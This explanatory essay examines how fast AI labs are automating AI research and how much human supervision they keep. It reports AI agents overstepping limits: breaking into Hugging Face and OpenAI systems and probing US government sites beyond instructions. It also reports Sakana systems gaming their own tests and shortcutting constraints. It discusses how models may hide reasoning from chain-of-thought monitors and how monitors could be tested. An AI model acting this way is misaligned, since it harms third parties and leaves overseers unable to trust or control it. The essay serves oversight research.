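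Some of the press treated running time as output. Kahn began his Fortune article by saying that OpenAI's agents produce "more than three days of research output" for every day its researchers work. But an agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug logs as much time as one that spends eight hours completing an experiment, and an agent that does the same job in half the time logs half as much. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) makes the same objection, and *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) warns against reading the number as three extra researchers.

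The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, which the company published in November. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, six people with agents do as much as ten without them, so each person is about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate is crude. It is too high if a team that loses 40 per cent of its people loses less than 40 per cent of its output, and it may be too low if some respondents were reluctant to give up colleagues. Even so, 1.7 is far below the 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher that OpenAI was recording by October.

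| Measure | September report | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per researcher per workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Daily agent use, median researcher | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily agent use, 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |

Between the two reports, the median researcher's bill quadrupled while average running time less than doubled. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautions that spending can rise because researchers switch to more expensive models or because the models behave differently. Spending is therefore no better than running time as a measure of research.

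OpenAI's other measures are closer to research itself. The number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Codex use rose too, but OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot over the period, and that alone would lead researchers to run more experiments.

The clearest sign of time saved is in routine technical support. Researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of OpenAI's main support channels, and the company knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. Fewer people came to several teams' office hours for failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Agents have taken over work that used to interrupt both the person asking and the person answering. High-level planning, however, was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

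### Can the intern do a few days' work?

OpenAI's definition of the intern includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher "a few days". The longest tasks discussed in its September post would take four to eight hours. In the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on these tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used another agent to judge success and left out cases with unclear outcomes.

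Frequent help is consistent with the definition, which includes the phrase "under human direction", but it makes the system less like an intern who completes a task alone and more like one who needs to consult the supervisor within the day.

The November figures count only tasks that agents finished without intervention. On tasks of two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI had changed its method since September, so the figures in the two reports don't form one series. It also warned that part of the rise may have come from researchers learning to give agents more suitable tasks, rather than from improvements in the models.

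Neither set of figures covers tasks lasting a few days, but the trend allows a rough estimate. In October, doubling the length of a task cut the success rate by about a quarter, from 46 to 35 per cent. If each further doubling had the same effect, agents working without help would complete about 20 per cent of tasks lasting 16 to 32 hours, or two to four working days. They would complete more with help, which the definition allows.

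That is probably enough to satisfy OpenAI's wording, which sets no success rate. The published evidence shows that the assistant can often do a morning's work alone, and sometimes a day's. It doesn't show how the system performs on the longest tasks in the definition, which made the goal ambitious.

### METR's measurement of Anthropic's pace

The most detailed outside study of research speed inside a frontier lab is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

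METR spent eleven weeks on the study, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

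The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale so that models released years apart can be compared. METR estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR suggested that the figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

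The scores of unreleased models make it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one could argue this from public models alone. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one by choosing convenient methods.

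Readers can check only part of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remain quite uncertain about them. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's weighing of that evidence. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, and that the results may not carry over to work without clear answers.

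### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but it thinks other factors played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the explanation.

A change in training may have contributed to Anthropic's acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's page of notes that has been updated since, compares it with an earlier acceleration at OpenAI. The index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and almost all of that change came from OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents, which were then too weak to help much. Anthropic's scores also began to rise about twice as fast a year or so later. If Anthropic took longer to apply the same kind of training on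 a large scale, agents might have had little to do with its acceleration.

This explanation fits METR's view of how the acceleration began. METR's 80 per cent, however, refers to why progress is still fast, and METR can't publish its reasons. A new training method might double the pace once and leave it there, as seems to have happened at OpenAI, whereas agents that speed up research should speed it up more as they improve. Another year of scores would help to distinguish the two explanations.

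The machines on which researchers test ideas may also deserve some of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Research labour includes work by both people and AI, and research compute is the computation spent on experiments. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more effective, the company would have had good reason to spend more on experiments. If both inputs triple, software progress also triples, and based on the exponents, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain and compute for 45 per cent. Some of the added labour comes from new staff, so AI's own share can easily fall below half, as Tadepalli concludes.

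Better agents can speed up research in this way only if the company keeps finding more chips. Separating AI's contribution from that of the extra computation therefore matters for predictions about 2028, although one could argue that AI deserves credit for both because it made the computation worth buying.

Other researchers have used the doubled pace to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra notes that capability depends on both training computation and how efficiently a lab uses it. If both normally triple in a year, their combined gain is 9-fold, and doubling the pace would make it 81-fold. If computation still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which is three years of efficiency gains in one. Researchers also need experiments to find those gains. If labour and experiments matter equally and the number of experiments follows its previous trend,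 researchers have to work nine (3²) times as fast.

Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, which she raises to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. This roughly agrees with informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a 12-fold gain, though such estimates tend to be too high, as Anthropic has said. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from the eightfold increase in code per Anthropic engineer and gets a less precise result. Assuming the new code is as good as the old, every model Kwa tried gave a gain of more than 2 times per researcher. Others at METR disagree with that analysis.

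OpenAI's survey estimate of 1.7 is far below 10. The companies may differ, but the surveys also asked different things. Cotra describes people who do everything ten times faster, including thinking, while OpenAI asked people how many colleagues they would give up.

### What could hold OpenAI back

METR's result covers Anthropic, and nobody knows whether OpenAI has accelerated as much. If it has, the roughly fifteen months left until March 2028 would bring about as much progress as two and a half years at the old pace.

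OpenAI's task data allows another rough projection. In March, agents completed 23 per cent of tasks lasting two to four hours without help. In October, they completed 35 per cent of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could handle at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least near those rates. If it doubles every seven months until March 2028, agents will then complete about a third of tasks lasting 22 to 43 hours, or roughly three to five days' work. If it doubles every three and a half months, they will complete the same share of tasks lasting three to six weeks. The slower rate would produce a better intern, while at the faster rate the tasks would begin to resemble the "larger research projects" that Pachocki promised in 2025. Even then, a success rate of one in three would be a weak basis for calling the system fully automated.

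Computing power is the most obvious limit. Tadepalli uses a formula in which, with research compute held fixed, ten times as much labour makes software progress 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about 12.6 times as fast. On this model, a shortage of chips slows researchers but never stops them. The real limit could be tighter, because some ideas work only at large scale and extra labour can't replace the experiments needed to test them.

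Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave some support to both views on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, less than outsiders had typically estimated. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to automate research, because researchers produce better algorithms. But Kaplan also called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Even if a lab can train an excellent model without a record-breaking final run, it may still need an enormous number of experiments to find out how.

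OpenAI expects computation to matter more as other obstacles shrink. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders have little way to examine that conclusion.

Research judgement is harder to put into a formula. According to The Rundown AI, researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for its November report criticised agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Helping to generate insights still falls short of deciding which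 ones the company should pursue, but the change between two closely related models is the best sign so far that agents are moving beyond building and running experiments.

Checking the results also takes time. On 6 October OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in an argument that affected other work, and revised fourteen more. Most results about training methods have no equivalent of a proof checker, so if an automated researcher produced a hundred promising findings a week, people might have to verify them all themselves.

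A company could also miss a 2028 target date because it chose to slow down, rather than because the technology failed. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit general AI progress, and OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer after a security incident.

### What outsiders forecast

Forecasts for the automation of research range from 2027 to the middle of the century, largely because the forecasters have different events in mind.

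The earliest date comes from Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, who extends a trend at Anthropic to near-full automation by the end of 2027. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. Some of the ratings behind the estimate come from Claude itself.

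The projected date depends heavily on the assumed curve. If Claude's share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 100 per cent in about February 2028, just before OpenAI's date. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, which is common when a new technology spreads, would reach 95 per cent as early as March 2027. Neither curve allows for a final group of tasks that resists automation, probably including the choice of research direction.

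In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change, so his forecast depends partly on whether that progress carries over to research without a proof checker.

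The researcher Ege Erdil is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about an even broader event: AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its June 2026 paper, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives medians for those who assume this will happen this century.

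| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | AI does nearly all of Anthropic's research | End of 2027 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years of November 2026 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any expert | About a 20% chance before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
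| Superforecasters | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
| Experts | The same | Median 2050 |

OpenAI could meet its goal in March 2028 without proving Erdil or the panel wrong, because a system that carries out deep-learning research under supervision need not be able to do a lawyer's job or cause an intelligence explosion. Patel's first forecast is the closest to OpenAI's goal, but it sets a higher standard of quality, since an automated researcher could be useful well before it equals the best people in the field.

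The panel made its forecasts in April and May, before METR's assessment and OpenAI's autumn proofs. Some members might give earlier dates now, as Patel did. But the forecasts might also change little, because most of the occupations in the panel's question have nothing to do with mathematics or AI research.

### What to look for by early 2028

OpenAI could make the goal easier to judge by saying now how long a project the system should handle, how vague the instructions may be and how often it should succeed. A reasonable standard would be that the system completes at least half of a set of projects chosen beforehand, each with a goal stated in a sentence or two and requiring a month of a skilled researcher's work. The company's published figures only cover tasks of up to a day, so results on month-long projects would be a real advance even if they fell short of that standard.

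The origin of the ideas in OpenAI's models would be equally informative. Agents seem to have contributed some of the ideas in GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI has an automated researcher by 2028, its next flagship model should contain several important changes that agents proposed, tested and recommended without a person suggesting the direction. The number of agent-proposed experiments the company ran, and whether they succeeded as often as those people proposed, would be better measures than the amount of planning text, since agents can write any number of plans that nobody uses.

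Human interventions should also become rarer and shift towards supervision, such as approving a large training run. A person who notices that the agent has misunderstood the question and explains it again is doing part of the research. Heaven reports that Pachocki imagines "a whole research lab in a data center", and a lab that needed that kind of help every day would hardly fit the description.

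An outside group with access like METR's at Anthropic could then measure OpenAI's overall pace, using a separate account of how much the company's research compute had grown. Faster progress alone wouldn't show that OpenAI had an automated researcher, because an AI intern that makes people more productive can cause it too. The most direct test would be to assign real research questions at random to agents working alone, people working with agents and people working without them, and have reviewers judge the findings without knowing who produced them. OpenAI has enough researchers and questions to start a small version of this test in 2027, and the results would be far more informative than another count of agent-workdays.

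## How much human supervision each programme keeps

At all four labs, people choose what the agents work on and can switch them off. The labs differ mainly in who checks the work in between. A scientist who uses Co-Scientist reads the ranked hypotheses before anyone tests them, whereas OpenAI's agents now run for so many hours that other AI systems do most of the monitoring.

| Programme | Who sets the goal | Who checks the work | Who can stop it |
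|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its research staff | Automated monitors, then staff when a monitor raises an alarm | Staff for a single run, the company for a whole training programme |
| Anthropic | Its research staff | Other copies of Claude, then staff | The company, under its own voluntary policy |
| Google DeepMind: Co-Scientist | The scientist using it | The scientist and a laboratory | The scientist |
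| Google DeepMind: AlphaEvolve | Whoever writes the problem and the score | A scoring program | Whoever is running it |
| Sakana AI | Whoever writes the task | Auditing agents, then people | Whoever is running it |

### Reading the model's reasoning

In March 2026 Pachocki was relying on two safeguards for OpenAI's automated researcher. One was to keep powerful agents in restricted environments, where they can reach few important systems. The other was *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which another model reads the reasoning an agent writes down as it works. In his September essay, *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki calls this monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking how its models behave.

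If the agent in the text-ordering experiment wrote in its reasoning that it could give the sorted runs extra computation without anyone noticing, a monitor reading that reasoning could raise an alarm before the false result reached anyone. This works only if the agent keeps writing such things down. OpenAI therefore tries to reward its models only for their results, without rewarding or punishing their reasoning, so that training gives them no direct incentive to hide a bad plan. If it punished the sentence about extra computation, the model might learn to omit the sentence but still follow the plan. Pachocki says OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, from users mainly to protect that reasoning from this kind of pressure.

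By September he was reporting that OpenAI could rely on the method less and less, for three reasons:

- Agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other agents. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so some of the pressure may reach the reasoning too.
- The models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- They can do much more without writing any reasoning down.

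The last of these looks the hardest to fix, because a monitor can't read reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Pachocki still hopes that combining the written reasoning with signals from inside the network will help. Mowshowitz, in *an alien mind jakub pachocki warns us*, finds him more optimistic than many others and notes that he leaves out some possible causes, including that discussions of chain-of-thought monitoring are now widespread in models' training data.

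OpenAI had already started to use those internal signals. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a multi-stage system in which small detectors check the model's internal activity at every word or part of a word it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

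If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI aims to alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes. It expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so an agent could have up to an hour before anyone stops it. That delay is probably acceptable for a slow training run in a sealed environment, but it is long for an agent that has escaped one.

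Monitoring on this scale takes roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the work being monitored. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. It also requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools.

### Slowing down while building defences

Pachocki concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". But he also says the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI, since such models could secure computer systems, stop rogue agents as they act and invent new protective measures. Kahn calls this argument circular because it proposes more powerful AI as a defence against powerful AI, and finds it somewhat contradictory that Pachocki also endorses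 a slowdown.

The two claims are compatible as written. Pachocki presents defence as the best argument for speed, but he doesn't say it outweighs everything else. He also warns against using it as "an excuse for recklessness". And a lab can keep training smarter models without going as fast as it can.

Whether the claims conflict in practice depends on who slows down. Suppose attackers get a comparable model six months after the leading labs do, so defenders have six months to fix the weaknesses it could exploit. If the leading labs delay their next model by three months and the attackers don't, the defenders lose half that time. If the attackers depend on copying the leading labs, they are delayed by three months too, and the defenders lose no time. Slowing down is therefore mainly a risk to defence when the leading labs do it alone. This fits Pachocki's call for international coordination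 and for mandatory safety bars enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

Some of the defensive work doesn't need a smarter model. Pachocki says there is a narrow window in which to secure critical systems with the best models available, and a pause in training would not prevent that. Defensive work that needs smarter models also needs them to be trustworthy, and a lab that can't monitor its next model can't safely put it in charge of a power grid's security. By his own argument, better monitoring has to come before the defences that need smarter models. Pachocki's essay doesn't specify how much confidence in monitoring would be enough, and the two aims could conflict over that threshold.

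Pachocki's account of competition is more troubling. He writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but that this doesn't mean he thinks greatly accelerating the field is the right collective choice. Every rival could say the same, and then all of them would accelerate while wishing that nobody did. Mowshowitz quotes Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, as saying that it is hard to rely on every company to slow down voluntarily. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* that OpenAI published the essay on the same day as its figures on how much faster its researchers were working.

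### What happened when OpenAI paused

OpenAI had a chance to act on this reasoning before Pachocki published it. In July 2026, its agents compromised systems at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, as well as part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

On 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service its training runs used, and later restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Other research continued, some under stronger controls. In mid-August the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to test the safeguards.

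A second set of restrictions limited Astra to higher-security environments from 7 August, when early evidence suggested that it might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's voluntary policy on severe risks. Over the next week, the computation allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

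OpenAI published only these percentages, but they are enough to work out the shares. If Astra-class models had *A* units before the restrictions, they lost 0.592*A*. Other models gained 85 per cent of that, or about 0.503*A*. Since this was a 17.2 per cent rise, they must have started with 0.503*A*/0.172, or about 2.9*A*. Setting the original total at 100 gives the following.

| Reinforcement-learning computation | Before | A week later |
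|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25 | 10 |
| Other models | 75 | 87 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

The restrictions cut work on Astra, the most dangerous model, by more than half, but reduced the total by only about 2 per cent. They seem to have contained Astra but did very little to slow OpenAI down, because researchers had other uses for the chips. Some of what the researchers learned from other models would probably apply to Astra later, because a better training method often works on more than one model.

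This was one week at one company, and computation is an imperfect measure of progress because researchers may learn less from an hour on an older model than from an hour on the newest one. The replacement work could also have been safety research, which a pause should make room for, though OpenAI describes it only as training and experimentation on other models. Still, to slow AI development, a pause would have to limit a lab's total computation, or at least what the freed chips may be used for. OpenAI says discussions about pace should cover this.

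OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the restrictions began. Later that month the company paused training again. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company had been reviewing incidents in which agents searching federal websites went beyond their instructions. Those incidents dated from the summer, so they don't necessarily show that the August safeguards failed. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

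In both cases OpenAI chose when to stop and set its own conditions for starting again. Its policy position, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, goes further by calling for labs to coordinate their pace, and for governments to change the labs' incentives and help monitor them.

### Anthropic's proposed speed limit

Anthropic's chief executive drew a similar conclusion from the same summer. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Part 2, published on 30 November, proposes a legal requirement for labs to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators access like that of employees. Governments could also block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger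 model to help build the next one.

Such a wait would have a modest effect now and a large one if recursive self-improvement greatly shortened the development cycle. If a lab takes 180 days to build each model, a 90-day wait could lengthen the cycle by at most half, and probably by much less, because people and the previous model would keep working. If AI had cut the cycle to 30 days, the same wait could make it up to four times as long. The wait would also give evaluators time to study a model before its work became part of its successor.

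OpenAI's August figures suggest that the wait would delay research by less than its full length, because the lab could still use its chips and older agents. A law would also need a clear test for "much stronger", or a lab could avoid the wait by releasing many slightly better models.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next, and will delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The 14-day wait adds at most 8 per cent to a 180-day cycle. A longer wait would disadvantage only Anthropic, which is a reasonable argument for a law, but it also makes the voluntary step a weak test of how the legal one would work.

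In the September essay, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of "regulatory capture". This is when an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself, often by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford. The objection has some force against the November plan's compulsory audits and resident evaluators, which would be a small expense for Anthropic and possibly a large one for a new company. It applies less well to the waiting period, which would mostly affect whichever lab had just built the strongest model and so would give its rivals time to catch up.

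Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a different objection to the September essay. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change this, but asks why the industry should police itself, especially when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The November plan partly answers this by giving governments the power to block training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is more sympathetic to pacing but complains that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

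For now, no such law restrains either company. Anthropic says it has met its threshold for accelerated research, which brings further safety duties but doesn't require it to stop. Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### Google keeps the scientist in charge

Google DeepMind has less need for such rules for Co-Scientist, because the system produces a list of ideas and cannot carry them out. A bad hypothesis can waste a laboratory's time, but only if a person chooses it and does the experiment. Google DeepMind makes users responsible for any decision they base on the results. According to Nature Asia, both Google and FutureHouse, which built Robin, say a scientist would always be in the loop.

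Human supervision offers little protection if the supervisor intends harm. Someone could ask Co-Scientist for help with a weapon, and the system's skill in biology would make its help more dangerous. Google therefore commissioned independent tests of how far people could misuse the system for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear purposes. It used the findings to build *classifiers*, programs that flag unethical research goals and reduce the chance that the system reveals unsafe information.

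The announcement gives no figures for how well the classifiers work. Their task is difficult because harmful requests are presumably rare and can look like ordinary research. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 research goals are dangerous, and a classifier catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would let one dangerous goal through and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Google would then have to block many legitimate scientists or pay experts to review their requests.

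In May 2026, Nature published an editorial, *Why AI cannot do good science without humans*, alongside the Co-Scientist and Robin papers. Evidence from the two systems supports the title's claim for the laboratory science they do. In Robin's case, a human analysis found a much smaller drug effect than the system had. The claim is harder to defend as a permanent one, because AlphaEvolve already searches for programs with nobody checking each step, and Gottweis and colleagues expect automated laboratories to run Co-Scientist's experiments one day. Google keeps human supervision partly on principle and partly because of what its system can't yet do.

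### Sakana AI's promises for self-improvement

Sakana AI, by contrast, designed The AI Scientist to save people from doing each step. The company has kept some decisions for people, such as withdrawing its accepted workshop paper, but under its plan for recursive self-improvement, agents would check changes to their own models.

Sakana AI acknowledges that some of its earlier self-improving systems drifted away from the conditions they were built for, some changed themselves in ways that passed benchmarks but failed in real use, and some found shortcuts around their constraints. The company calls these problems central to recursive self-improvement. It promises to publish openly, including negative results, and to build "verifiable safeguards" into its self-improvement loops from the start.

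It has kept the first promise at least in part, because the paper on The Agentic Scientist describes how agents changed their own test and how people discovered it. Outsiders can't yet judge the second, because the announcement doesn't specify what the safeguards are, who would verify them or what would make the company halt a loop. Open publication also becomes riskier as the methods become more powerful, since other people could copy them without the safeguards.

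OpenAI's new controls delayed research, and its monitors use a lot of computation. This suggests that supervision does limit capability, at least in the short run, although Sakana AI says that responsible self-improvement "is not a constraint on capability". Sakana AI also works at a much smaller scale than OpenAI. Its agents have improved small models, and a mistake there usually means a bad paper. At OpenAI and Anthropic, agents help to build some of the most capable models in the world and work inside the companies' own systems. This difference explains much of the disagreement over what to hand over to agents. Sakana AI can let an experiment run and inspect it afterwards, but if a lab's agent breaks into another company's computers, inspecting its work afterwards is too late to prevent the damage.

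### Evidence that would justify less supervision

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes four safeguards for labs whose agents significantly automate or speed up AI development. A lab should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its models, even when agents do the work. It should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computers, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. It should quickly tell its government about potentially catastrophic risks and have strong information security. These are minimum conditions for automation, so a lab that wants to remove people from the work should have to meet further conditions.

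People may step in less often because the agents have improved, or because they have stopped checking the agents' work. A fall in the number of human interventions therefore wouldn't be enough to show that the agents need less supervision.

Testers could get better evidence by instructing some agents to sabotage experiments, hide results or reach forbidden systems, and counting how many of these attempts the monitors catch. If the monitors caught all of 30 attempts, testers could be 95 per cent confident only that the true miss rate was below about 10 per cent. To bring that limit down to 1 per cent, the monitors would have to catch about 300 in a row. If agents made ten serious attempts a month, a 10 per cent miss rate would let through about one a month, and a 1 per cent rate about one every ten months.

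The testers should repeat this with the chain of thought hidden from the monitors. If the monitors still caught nearly as many attempts, the decline Pachocki describes would matter much less. If they caught far fewer, a lab would have good reason to keep people closely involved, or to hold back models that write down less of their reasoning.

An agent told to sabotage work may be easier to catch than one that does so for its own reasons, so the models' ordinary behaviour matters too. Pachocki wants future AI to hold human values whether or not it believes people are supervising it. Testers could compare how agents behave when they seem to be watched and when they seem not to be, on tasks unlike those in their training. The tasks need to vary widely, because good behaviour on one kind of test is weak evidence about behaviour on others. In the July incident, according to Pachocki, the agents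 kept to a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits.

A lab could then hand over work in stages, beginning with experiments it can easily repeat or undo. The relevant figure for The Agentic Scientist would be how often people still find a serious fault in a paper that has passed every automatic check, and for Co-Scientist, how often its top-ranked hypotheses pass independent laboratory tests. Handing over a large training run would need much stronger evidence, because the resulting model may do the next round of research.

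Changes to the monitors need stronger evidence than any other change. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the monitor and the agent are versions of the same model, they may miss the same faults, so an outside group should plant faults to test the monitors and publish how many they missed.
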